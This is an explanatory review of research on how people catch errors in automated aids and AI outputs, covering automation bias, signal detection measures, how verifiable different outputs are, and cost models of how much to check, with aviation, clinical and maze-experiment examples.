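# How well people catch errors in automated outputs, and how this depends on whether the output can be checked

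## Errors in automated recommendations and how their detection is measured

Automated aids are systems that give a person an alert, a diagnosis, a recommendation or a finished piece of work. Their outputs include a stall warning in a cockpit, the interpretation that an electrocardiogram machine prints beside the tracing, and a contract drafted by a language model. All of these aids are sometimes wrong, and the usual safeguard is a person who can accept, correct or reject the output. Laws and ethical guidelines around the world now call for human oversight of AI in high-risk settings, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that such oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors. How often people detect them varies widely, and depends in large part on how hard the task is and how quickly and easily a person can establish the ground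 truth, meaning the facts that determine whether an output is right or wrong.

On 30 July 1992, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) jet had just taken off from John F. Kennedy airport in New York when its stick shaker falsely warned of a stall, in which the wing loses lift. The device, which warns pilots by rattling the control column, went off because a sensor had malfunctioned. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, NTSB (1992), the first officer, who was flying, said "You got it", and the captain took control, closed the thrust levers, landed, and turned off the runway to avoid a barrier at its end. All 292 people aboard survived, ten of them with injuries, but the aircraft was a total loss. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA, pilots could not have found the fault in their preflight checks, and the system's automatic monitoring did not turn on a fault light. The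 NTSB blamed the design of the warning system, TWA's maintenance, and poor coordination between the two pilots, which led to their "inappropriate response to a false stall warning".

*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a machine had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

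The pilots had other instruments in front of them and only seconds to consult them. A clinician can ask a cardiologist to reread the tracing the next day. If nobody rereads it, people may discover the mistake through a side effect of the drugs, or not at all. In some work, people never learn whether a recommendation was right. For example, an employer who follows an algorithm's advice to turn down an applicant does not find out how that applicant would have done the job. Detecting unfairness is also difficult because, as Langer and colleagues point out, the checker has to choose a standard of fairness before any output can count as an error.

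### Omission errors, commission errors and over-reliance

The terms for these mistakes come from aviation research. Linda Skitka's group at the University of Illinois, working with Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center, studied the errors that people make because they have an automated aid. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two kinds. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not detect it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong directive or warning from the aid, either without checking it against other available information or despite information that contradicts it.

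The TWA crew made a commission error because they acted on a false warning. If the sensor had instead failed to trigger the shaker during a real stall, a crew that relied on the shaker would have made an omission error. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell and colleagues found that participants made both kinds of error. They overlooked prescribing errors when the software raised no alert, and they acted on alerts that were clinically incorrect.

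Skitka's definition of a commission error covers both failing to look at the other evidence and looking at it but giving it less weight than the aid's advice. Making the evidence easier to find should help people who didn't look, but there is less reason to expect it to help people who looked and discounted it.

Automation bias is supposed to cause both kinds of error. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That is, people use the aid's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves. Because this definition describes a way of thinking, an error is only indirect evidence of the bias. For example, a pilot might weigh everything there was time to weigh and still follow a false stall warning just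 after lift-off, because a real stall then would leave almost no height in which to recover.

The term "complacency" came into the research from aviation accident and incident reports, and critics have long complained that it can mean almost anything. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, says the literature has equated it with overconfidence, self-satisfaction, a low index of suspicion and loss of situation awareness, among other things. A more usable definition is monitoring an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. Under that definition, one missed failure is weak evidence of complacency. A gauge that fails once in ten thousand hours needs few checks, and someone who checks it as often as they should will still miss a failure now and then. To show complacency, a researcher has to measure how much people monitor the system as well as whether they miss failures,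 and needs some account of how much monitoring would have been enough.

Researchers had usually studied complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed them together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

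### False rejections

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a person identifies as wrong. The clinicians in the electrocardiogram study accepted a quarter of the wrong labels, so their detection rate was presumably about three quarters. A detection rate alone is very little evidence of how well someone checks, because a clinician who overruled every diagnosis of atrial fibrillation would have had a rate of 100% and would have left patients who really had the condition untreated.

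A count of the errors people catch leaves out the rate of false rejection, which is how often they treat a correct output as wrong. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) design a test of how well people work with AI assistants. They note that scoring only the errors caught would reward suspicion, so they place true but surprising statements beside the planted errors and score candidates on leaving the true statements alone.

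Signal detection theory combines the two rates. Let H, the hit rate, be the share of wrong outputs that the checker flags, and let F, the false alarm rate, be the share of right outputs that the checker flags. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas assume that every output gives the checker some impression of wrongness, and that these impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for right outputs and one, with a higher average, for wrong outputs. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the centres of the curves, and when it is zero the checker cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. The checker flags any output whose impression of wrongness exceeds a threshold, and the criterion,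 c, is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is positive when the checker wants strong evidence before flagging an output and negative when the checker flags readily.

Suppose a checker goes through 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Right outputs | 9 | 81 | 90 |

Here H is 0.7 and F is 0.1, which gives a d' of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.4. The checker classified 7 wrong and 81 right outputs correctly, an accuracy of 88%. Someone who accepted every output without reading it would have been 90% accurate without catching any errors.

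Whether this checker improves the work depends on what happens to the 16 flagged outputs. If a careful second look settles each one correctly, only three errors remain and the finished work is 97% right, after nine unnecessary rechecks. If the checker instead overwrites every flagged output immediately, fixing the seven wrong ones and spoiling the nine right ones, the finished work has 12 errors, slightly more than the 10 the aid made.

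Accuracy also misleads when the criterion for flagging an output changes. With d' still at 1.8, a checker with a neutral criterion (c = 0) catches about 8 of the 10 errors, flags about 16 right outputs, and is 82% accurate. A checker with a strict criterion (c = 1) catches fewer than 5 errors, flags 2 or 3 right outputs, and is 92% accurate. Ranking these checkers by accuracy would favor the one who misses more than half of the errors.

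Where the threshold ought to be depends on how common errors are and on what each outcome is worth. Peh and colleagues give the standard result, which in the terms used here is

$$\beta^* = \frac{\Pr(\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})} \cdot \frac{V_{\text{pass}} + C_{\text{false rejection}}}{V_{\text{catch}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

V stands for the value of a correct decision and C for the cost of a mistaken one. The checker should flag an output only when the evidence is at least β* times as likely if the output is wrong as if it is right. With 90 right outputs to 10 wrong ones and equal stakes, β* is 9. The checker in the example flags at a ratio of about 2, which would make sense if catching an error mattered about four and a half times as much as leaving a right output alone. For a stall warning, accepting a true one matters more than catching a false one, because rejecting a true warning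 can kill everyone aboard. A crew should therefore need very strong evidence before rejecting any stall warning, even though they will then make a few commission errors by following false ones.

These measures are imprecise when there are few errors to catch. Catching seven errors out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. If a checker catches all ten or none, z(H) is infinite. Researchers commonly avoid this by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of wrong outputs, and doing the same for false alarms and correct outputs. Because of these problems, Peh and colleagues recommend estimating sensitivity across several tasks.

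Readers comparing studies also need to check how each one defines the signal, because a negative c can describe opposite behaviour. In the example above, the signal is an error by the aid, so a negative c describes a suspicious checker. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models how people take advice from AI, it describes someone inclined to accept the advice. The definition also affects which errors count as false alarms. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, a false alarm is a report of a cancer that isn't there, and participants made more of these when the computer gave an incorrect prompt than when it gave none. Those extra false alarms look like commission errors, and they would have been counted as misses if the signal had been the computer's mistakes.

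In an experiment reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. People who received recommendations declared a theme present on less evidence than people without help, with c lower by 0.19 to 0.34 depending on the design. The recommendations therefore changed which mistakes people made, and this did not show up in the accuracy scores. Knowledge of the task was associated with better sensitivity but made no difference to the criterion. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" towards a liberal threshold, which seems a little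 strong, since the baseline was a very cautious 1.16 and even the largest shift left people cautious on average.

### The unaided baseline

The electrocardiogram figure also lacks a baseline for how often the same clinicians would have misread the same tracings with no printed label. Some tracings are hard to read. If clinicians would have seen atrial fibrillation in a quarter of the same tracings without the label, the machine did no harm by suggesting it. The word "because" in Skitka's definition of an omission error implies this comparison. Yet Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the research in *Automation bias and verification complexity* and found that studies differed widely in how they reported automation bias, and that few tested it for statistical significance against a control condition.

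*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a well-known experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. This 60-point gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and the share of each depends on how accurate the readers would have been without suggestions. If they would have rated 75% of the images correctly alone, nearly all of the gap is harm, whereas if they would have rated 50% correctly, about half of it is help.

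Skitka's group gave students the same six simulated flight events, either with a monitoring aid that flagged none of them or without an aid. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 events, detecting about 59%, while those without it missed 0.18, detecting about 97%.

The 97% measures how often people notice the problem without the aid, and the drop of 38 percentage points measures how much the aid reduces detection. A detection rate of 59% with the aid could equally have come from a task on which people notice 59% of problems without it. In that case the aid would not have reduced detection, and removing it or warning people about it would not help.

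Commission errors are harder to compare in this way, because nobody can follow wrong advice they never received. The nearest equivalent is to give other people the same cases without advice and count how many reach the same wrong answer. People's accuracy without advice also affects how much they should check and overrule the AI. In the model in *Beyond AI advice*, leaning neither towards accepting nor towards overruling advice works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. Leaning towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate, and can make them worse when the person is.

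## What makes an automated output easy or hard to verify

How often people get a task wrong without an aid shows how difficult the task is, but it is a poor guide to how hard the aid's answer is to check. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while with pencil and paper, but multiplying 83 by 97 to check the answer takes under a minute. Copying 500 phone numbers into a spreadsheet is easy, but checking the copy is almost as much work as making it, because a wrong digit could be anywhere. Choosing between surgery and drugs for a patient is hard, and so is telling afterwards whether the choice was right, because nobody sees how the same patient would have done on the other treatment.

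Verifiability means how easily, quickly and conclusively a person can tell whether an output is right. It can differ between outputs of the same aid. When prescribing software warns that two drugs interact, the prescriber has one pair to look up. If the software gives no warning about a patient on eight drugs, a prescriber who wants to confirm that none of them interact has 28 pairs to look up, which means repeating the software's work. Missing warnings should therefore be harder to catch than false ones. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experimental papers, describes a similar pattern in five studies by Matzen and colleagues, in which about 1,400 people looked for objects in images with the help of detection software. Participants had more difficulty noticing that the software had missed an object than that it had marked something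 wrongly.

### The parts of verifiability

Some outputs have a decisive check, one that settles whether the output is right. For an answer to 83 × 97, that check is doing the multiplication. A biopsy comes close to a decisive check for a suspicious spot on a mammogram. A recommended treatment has no such check, because patients sometimes recover despite the wrong treatment or die despite the right one.

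Even a decisive check may be impractical because it takes too long or does harm. Reading a second instrument takes a pilot a few seconds, which is trivial in cruise but a large part of the time available just after take-off, as in the TWA accident. A biopsy puts a needle into a patient who may be healthy, so doctors can't order one for every mammogram just to check the software.

Other checks are easy only for people with the right skills. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out whether a court decision exists, but judging whether the decision supports the argument citing it takes legal training. Patterson and Kunar (2024) describe finding cancer in a mammogram as a difficult perceptual task, so a doctor without training in radiology would probably gain little from looking at the image again.

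The answer also has to arrive in time to stop the error. A biopsy result takes days, which is usually soon enough to prevent unnecessary treatment. But if the software and the radiologist both miss a cancer, the radiologist may not find out until the patient's next screening, a year or more later. People can still learn from an answer that comes this late.

A check is much less useful if its evidence comes from the same source as the output. In October 1996 an Aeroperú Boeing 757 took off from Lima with tape over the ports that sense outside air pressure, so its altimeters gave false readings. The crew asked air traffic control for their altitude, but the figure on the controller's screen came from the aircraft's transponder, which depended on the same blocked ports. The aircraft hit the sea, killing all 70 people aboard.

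People also need to know which evidence the aid has already used. Hondrich and Ruschemeier (2023), in *Bias through Verifiability*, give the example of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It had more than 130 input variables, and judges did not know that it left out the severity of the crime. A judge who considers severity important needs to know this to correct the score, because adjusting for severity would count it twice if the program had already included it.

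The table below describes eight outputs in these terms. The entries are rough and apply to someone checking the output under ordinary working conditions.

| Output | Decisive check | Time and attention | Skill | When the answer arrives | Independence of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude readout | Usually: a second altimeter | Seconds | Basic pilot training | At once | Good, unless both instruments share a pressure source |
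| Engine fire warning | Partial: smoke or engine readings can confirm a fire, but normal readings don't rule one out | Seconds, when attention is scarce | Pilot training | Partly at once, fully after landing | Good: separate sensors |
| Tailplane ice warning | Usually none in flight, because pilots can't see the tail | High: pilots have to interpret how the aircraft handles | High: the signs resemble those of wing ice | After landing, if the ice hasn't melted | Fair |
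| Drug interaction alert | Yes, for known interactions: a drug reference | A minute or so per pair of drugs | Clinical training | At once | Good, unless the alert and the reference share a database |
| Mammogram reading | Biopsy for a marked spot, nothing comparable for a clear result | Minutes to reread, much more for a biopsy | Radiology training | Days for a biopsy, often years for a missed cancer | Good for a biopsy, weaker for a rereading by someone who has seen the marks |
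| Treatment recommendation | None for a single patient | Often hours of reading or consultation | Specialist training | Weeks to years, and ambiguous even then | Good, if a colleague judges the case without seeing the recommendation |
| Legal citation | Yes for whether the case exists, less so for whether it supports the argument | A minute to find the case, longer to read it | Little to find the case, legal training to read it | At once | Good, if the text comes from court records |
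| Computer-checked proof | Yes: a proof checker | Little, apart from reading the theorem | Mathematics, and the checker's language | Seconds to hours | Good: the checker is separate from whatever wrote the proof |

A proof checker is a program that checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. A mathematician still has to read the theorem's statement to make sure it means what people think it means, but can skip the thousands of steps in the proof. So a proof that no human could find may still be one of the easiest outputs to verify. Treatment recommendations are among the hardest, even when the choice looks routine.

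Outputs within a single row can also differ in how easy they are to check, since some tumours are more obvious on a mammogram than others. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026), Heudel and colleagues found automation bias to be especially pronounced in ambiguous cases, in rare conditions, under time pressure, and where the software encouraged people to accept its output by default. The last of these depends on the software's design rather than on the patient or the disease. Design also affects how much work a check takes, because designers can put the evidence beside the recommendation or three screens away.

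Hondrich and Ruschemeier divide verifiability differently, into the complexity of checking the system, the user's propensity to check (which depends on things such as confidence and tiredness), and the context, such as time constraints. They argue that strength in one factor can't make up for weakness in another, so the weakest limits overall verifiability. This is plausible at the extremes, since a clear display doesn't help someone who has no time to look at it. But their evidence is that studies which changed a single factor found an effect on automation bias, which would also happen if the factors simply added up. If only the weakest factor mattered, improving any of the others should have had no effect.

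### Verification complexity and automation bias

The main evidence that automation bias is associated with hard-to-check outputs comes from a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera. They searched nine databases covering medicine, engineering, psychology and business for studies from 1983 to 2015 in which people made errors while using automation. Participants had to be able to do the task by hand and to verify whether the automation was correct. The search found 890 papers, of which 40 met the review's criteria, and only six of those were in health care.

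Lyell and Coiera grouped the tasks in these studies, noted whether participants had other work to do at the same time, and rated each task for verification complexity, the mental work needed to confirm that the automated aid is right. Hondrich and Ruschemeier explain that the rating depends on how many steps it takes to check an output, where a step is acquiring, transforming, interpreting or using a piece of information. Jung and Salado (2024), in *Exploring A Verification Complexity Framework*, also describe it as a count of information-processing tasks.

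Suppose an automated system monitors an engine's oil temperature. If the dial has a red zone, a person can check the system in roughly two steps, by looking at the needle and seeing whether it is in the red. If the display shows only a number, the person must also recall the limit and compare the number with it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which Bailey and Scerbo tested similar displays. Participants monitored the system less well when they saw raw numbers and had to remember critical values for four types of parameter than when they saw gauges with the critical regions marked. The result is consistent with the idea of verification complexity, but it can't separate the difficulty of checking the automation from the difficulty of doing the task, because in monitoring the two are much the same activity. Someone watching the engine without automation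 would have to remember the same limits.

Jung and Salado found no agreed definition of verification complexity in systems engineering. In most of the work they reviewed, researchers tie it directly to the complexity of the system under test. This makes sense for an engineer approving a whole aircraft. It is less useful for someone deciding whether to accept a single output, because a very complicated system can produce an answer that is easy to check, such as the factors of 8,051. Lyell and Coiera's count suits that decision better because it measures the work the person has to do.

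Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in studies where participants had a single task. These tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and had high verification complexity. The finding conflicted with the then-prevailing view in human factors research, which studies how people work with machines, that automation bias occurs only when people are doing several tasks at once. On that view, a person with nothing else to do should check the automation properly.

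Their explanation is cognitive load, meaning the demands on a person's attention and working memory. Doing several tasks at once can overload someone, but so can a single long and complicated check. Watching a gauge leaves a participant with attention to spare, while someone who has to compare a suggested diagnosis with a dozen symptoms and test results may skip part of the check even with no other work to do. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, which Lyell and Coiera wrote with five colleagues, adds that complexity appears to accumulate across simultaneous tasks. This would explain why earlier researchers thought multitasking was essential. They mostly studied monitoring tasks that were each simple to check, so load became high only when participants had several at once.

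I would be wrong to treat both halves of this finding alike.

The review gives strong evidence that automation bias can occur without multitasking, since a few sound examples of bias in single tasks are enough to show this. Its evidence is much weaker for the claim that bias is associated with verification complexity, which depends on comparing tasks with one another.

Lyell and Coiera did the task ratings themselves, and other raters might count the steps differently. Counting steps also gives the same weight to reading a dial as to deciding whether a faint patch on a mammogram is a tumour. It doesn't capture how long the answer takes to arrive or whether the evidence is independent of the aid.

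A more serious problem is that the tasks came from different experiments, and nobody had varied verification complexity while keeping everything else the same. Diagnosis tasks differ from monitoring tasks in many ways besides the number of steps in a check. For example, participants in a monitoring study mostly wait for something to go wrong, while those in a diagnosis study have a recommendation from the start. Any of these differences could affect how often people follow the aid. The prescribing experiment came closer to isolating verification complexity by varying the amount of information in each case. It found no effect on automation bias, although the variation may have been too small.

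The shortage of control conditions matters especially here because tasks that are hard to check are often also hard to do, so people would get more of them wrong even if they ignored the aid.

The review also covers only tasks in which participants could verify the automation, so it can't show what happens when no decisive check exists, as with many treatment recommendations. The pattern might continue, with still more automation bias, or people might rely more on their own opinions when they know they can't check.

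Lyell and Coiera conclude, fairly cautiously, that strategies against automation bias "might focus on cognitive load reduction". Hondrich and Ruschemeier make a stronger claim, citing the review as reporting that measures to reduce cognitive load were the most effective.

### Verification demands in newer experiments

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 more recent papers, published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. Nearly half of the participants came from one study, in which 9,000 people classified aircraft. Health care was the most common field, with 11 papers. They conclude that cognitive load and task complexity both affect automation bias, and that this supports Lyell and Coiera's emphasis on verification complexity.

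The experiments the review cites for this support it only indirectly. Zhang and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 23 people who were classifying images, and found that harder decisions increased workload and contributed to over-reliance. Cecil and colleagues gave 1,403 people advice on personnel selection, and found that complex explanations added to cognitive load. Neither experiment isolates the work of checking, because harder decisions change the difficulty of the task itself and complex explanations add material to read. The review also has the baseline problem, because the most common measure of automation bias in its 35 papers was how often people agreed with incorrect recommendations.

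In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, forty participants estimated counts and solved spatial reasoning problems with suggestions from an AI. The suggestions influenced their answers more when they had less time to decide after seeing them. Participants were better at resisting the suggestions on the spatial problems, even under time pressure. Romeo and Conti attribute this to the greater role of logic in those problems. Another possible reason is that a proposed solution to a spatial problem is easier to check than an estimated count, which people can verify for certain only by counting.

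Romeo and Conti use "verification intensity" to mean how much checking people do, as distinct from how much a task demands. Their evidence on it comes from *Check the box!*, an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues (2023) in which 93 people selected job candidates using an AI dashboard. The researchers recorded the time participants spent on each level of the dashboard, their clicks and the number of pages they visited. Participants who checked more made better selections. This is a correlation, and it might arise because conscientious people both check more and choose better.

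Another result from the same experiment gives some reason to doubt that checking was what improved the decisions. Some participants saw a single matching score for each candidate, while others saw separate scores for education, skills and personality. Those who saw the single score checked less, but their decisions were not significantly worse. However, with only 93 participants, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

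Time and clicks are also imperfect measures of checking. In one task, participants who had been told about possible system errors spent an average of 121 seconds on the dashboard's second level, compared with 234 seconds in the control group, which suggests they checked less. But they clicked more often on that level and spent longer on its detail pages (74 seconds, compared with 48). These differences are uncertain because the variation within each group was large.

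Three of the papers that Romeo and Conti reviewed found no automation bias, and all three used tasks that are hard to verify. The tasks involved decisions about teachers' contracts, police responses to incidents such as burglaries and stabbings, and mental health diagnoses. People tended to follow advice that matched what they already believed. In the study of teachers, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants were more willing to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name rather than a Dutch one. These results suggest that difficulty of checking is not enough on its own to produce automation bias. Romeo and Conti note that mental health practitioners tend to be averse to AI, which might explain the result of the mental health study. It may also be that people who can't settle a question with evidence rely on whatever they trust most, which is sometimes the aid and sometimes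 their own first opinion.

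## How people decide whether to check

Checking takes time, and most of the outputs that people check turn out to be right. Someone who reviews an aid's work all day therefore has to choose which outputs to check and how thoroughly. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss if the error passes, and c the cost of the check. On average, a check pays when

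$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Suppose an automated aid is wrong 2% of the time and each missed error costs $1,000. A check that reveals 90% of errors saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × $1,000, or $18. If the checker's time costs $1 a minute, the check is worthwhile as long as it takes less than 18 minutes. For a less verifiable output, where a check reveals only 40% of errors, the average saving falls to $8, and the check will probably take longer. Verifiability therefore affects the decision through both the share of errors a check reveals (d) and the cost of checking (c).

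If the aid then improves tenfold and is wrong only 0.2% of the time, the check that reveals 90% of errors is worth $1.80, and the one that reveals 40% is worth 80 cents. If the better check costs $5, it was worth making before the improvement but no longer is. Out of 1,000 outputs, the old aid got 20 wrong and checkers caught 18 of them, leaving two errors. The new aid gets two wrong and nobody checks, so the finished work is no more accurate than before, although the improvement saves $5,000 in checking.

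If checking the less verifiable output costs $10, however, nobody was checking it before the improvement, because the check was never worth the price. The improvement therefore cuts the number of errors that pass from 20 to two.

The rule leaves out false rejections. Suppose the better check also leads people to reject 5% of correct outputs, at a cost of $100 each. Since nearly all outputs are correct, these rejections cost about $5 per output. With the old aid, the check is still worth about $13. With the new aid, the check does more harm than good, even if it takes no time.

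People also have to estimate p, and they can be wrong. For example, they may put less effort into checking a prediction because it looks confident.

### When rare checking is reasonable

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that it can be rational to check a reliable system only rarely. An operator can look at only one display at a time, and checking one that almost never shows a fault leaves less time for those that often do. A single missed failure is therefore weak evidence of complacency.

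A made-up example shows that an operator who checks at the best interval can still miss most short failures. Suppose a pump controller fails once in 1,000 hours on average, each hour of unnoticed failure costs $1,000, and each look at the controller costs 50 cents of attention. An operator who looks every T hours spends 0.5/T dollars an hour on looking. Failures go unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, which costs 0.5T dollars per hour of operation. The total cost is lowest when the operator looks once an hour. If an experimenter staged a six-minute failure, this operator would miss it nine times out of ten. With a controller ten times as reliable, the best interval would be a little over three hours.

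Parasuraman and Manzey replied that researchers have to compare people's behaviour with a normative sampling rate, meaning how often someone ought to look. By that standard, an operator who looks at the original controller every four hours is complacent even if it never fails, but looking every hour is not complacent even if the operator misses a failure.

I think this reply saves the concept of complacency, but it makes complacency much harder to demonstrate.

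Few workplaces have good figures for how often a system fails and how much harm each failure causes. Checking is easier to measure in a laboratory, where researchers using AutoCAMS, a simulated life-support system, could record which of the relevant readings participants looked at. Even there, a complete check may require looking at more readings than is worthwhile.

### Experiments with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people's decisions to check depend on the effort and benefits involved. Across five online experiments, 731 participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. The main measure was overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong suggestions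 that participants accepted.

Mazes let researchers separate the difficulty of a task from the difficulty of checking the answer. When participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, they had to solve the maze to check it. When they also saw the AI's route highlighted, they could check it by following the line, because every wrong route went through a wall.

| Experiment | Participants | What varied | Result |
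|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size (10×10, 25×25 or 50×50) and whether the AI highlighted its route | Without highlighting, overreliance was higher on medium mazes than on small ones. Highlighting reduced it on large mazes but had no clear effect on the others |
| 2 | 340, including 170 from experiment 1 | Highlighted route or written directions ("left, up, right") | Overreliance was higher with written directions, on both medium and large mazes |
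| 3 | 286, including 255 from experiments 1 and 2 | How obvious the explanation made a wrong route, on large mazes | Overreliance was 0% among 15 people who saw the route change colour after it crossed a wall |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, on large mazes | Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Pay that people would give up for an explanation, out of 100 credits | People gave up about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions |

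Experiment 2 comes close to the comparison missing from Lyell and Coiera's review. The mazes and the AI's accuracy stayed the same, and both explanations described the AI's route, but the written directions took much more work to check. In a further analysis, people who got written directions relied on the AI about as much as people who got no explanation. So explanations seem to have helped only when they made checking easier. However, the researchers recruited the written-directions group after the first experiment instead of assigning people to the two explanations at random, which weakens the comparison.

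The 0% in experiment 3 comes from 15 people who each saw three wrong suggestions, and 45 decisions are too few to rule out a true rate of several percent. A colour change at the wall also comes close to telling people the answer, and an AI that could reliably mark its own mistakes this way could usually avoid making them.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice. Most of their results fit this but don't establish it, because a participant who accepts a wrong suggestion may have either not checked it or checked it badly. Highlighting makes checking quicker, but it also makes the error easier to see, so it could reduce overreliance even if no more people decided to check. Experiment 4 is better evidence of a choice, because the bonus changed only what people stood to gain.

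Even so, the participants probably weren't doing the calculation in money. With a 50-cent bonus and an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, a perfect check is worth 10 cents, which is about 30 seconds' pay at the study's basic rate of $4 for 20 minutes. With a 1-cent bonus, it is worth less than a second's pay. The first three experiments had no bonus, so anyone who checked must have had another motive, such as enjoying the mazes or wanting to do the job properly. The results support the direction of the rule much better than any particular numbers in it.

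It is also unclear how well the results carry over to other tasks. The same researchers had earlier ended two similar studies early, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, because there didn't seem to be a large effect. They suspect that even the longer passages were too easy, since many participants said they had just skimmed or searched for the relevant words. That is plausible, but the researchers have still shown the pattern only with mazes.

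People can also tell for certain whether a route through a maze works, and the explanations always showed the AI's route accurately. Good explanations of this kind are scarce in practice. Vasconcelos notes in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers have few techniques for making an answer much easier to check than to work out by hand.

### How long to check as the aid improves

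In much real work, people decide how long to check as well as whether to check at all. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this decision as a search. A draft contains at most one error that matters, and if the error is there, finding it takes κ minutes on average. The chance of finding it within t minutes is

$$d(t) = 1 - e^{-t/\kappa}$$

so each extra minute of checking achieves less than the one before. Fixing an error takes R minutes, and an error that passes costs L minutes of somebody's time later on. The checker wants to minimise the expected total:

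$$t + p\,d(t)\,R + p\,(1 - d(t))\,L$$

Another minute of checking is worth it as long as it lowers the expected cost of errors by more than a minute. This stops being true at

$$t^* = \kappa \ln\frac{p}{p^\dagger}, \qquad p^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{L - R}$$

If the error rate p is below the threshold p†, the checker shouldn't check at all. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and letting it pass wastes 600, so p† is about 0.85%.

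The chance that a draft still contains an unnoticed error after t minutes is p × e^(−t/κ). The best time to stop is when this chance has fallen to p†, the level at which another minute of checking isn't worth it. This level doesn't depend on the starting value p, so it is the same for every aid, but a checker with a worse aid has to work longer to reach it.

The table applies Lijo's example to a checker who knows the aid's error rate and to one who believes it is a tenth of the true rate.

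| True error rate | Checking time if the checker knows the rate | Errors that pass per 1,000 drafts | Checking time if the checker believes a tenth of the rate | Errors that pass per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 8.5 | 4.3 minutes | 85 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5 | 0.8 minutes | 85 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 8.5 | None | 20 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 8.5 | None | 10 |
| 0.5% | None | 5 | None | 5 |
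| 0.1% | None | 1 | None | 1 |

Checking time falls with the logarithm of the error rate. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% saves a well-informed checker 11.5 minutes per draft, but just as many errors get through. Fewer get through only once the aid is so accurate that people stop checking. Making the output easier to verify, however, reduces errors even while people are still checking. If the average time to find an error fell from 5 minutes to 2.5, p† would halve, and so would the number of errors that get through.

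Checkers who trust the output too much work faster but miss more errors. At a true error rate of 10%, an over-trusting checker appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the time lost later to the extra errors is included. Someone who makes the opposite mistake, believing the error rate is ten times higher than it is, loses only about 7 minutes, so a checker who is unsure should lean towards overestimating the error rate. It also takes a lot of evidence to justify not checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, somebody would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

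The prediction that errors stay exactly constant depends on assumptions about how the checker searches. If the checker stops at the first error instead of reading for a fixed time, the share of drafts that pass with an error rises slightly as the aid improves, from 0.60% when the aid's error rate is 30% to 0.84% when it is 2%. Other search patterns also change this share. The prediction that over-trust never makes work slower or better is more robust, because it holds however the chance of finding an error grows with time.

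Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers rather than people. One Claude model checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures and either no errors or one deliberately inserted error. It could look up lines in the companies' filings, and its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 600 minutes. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

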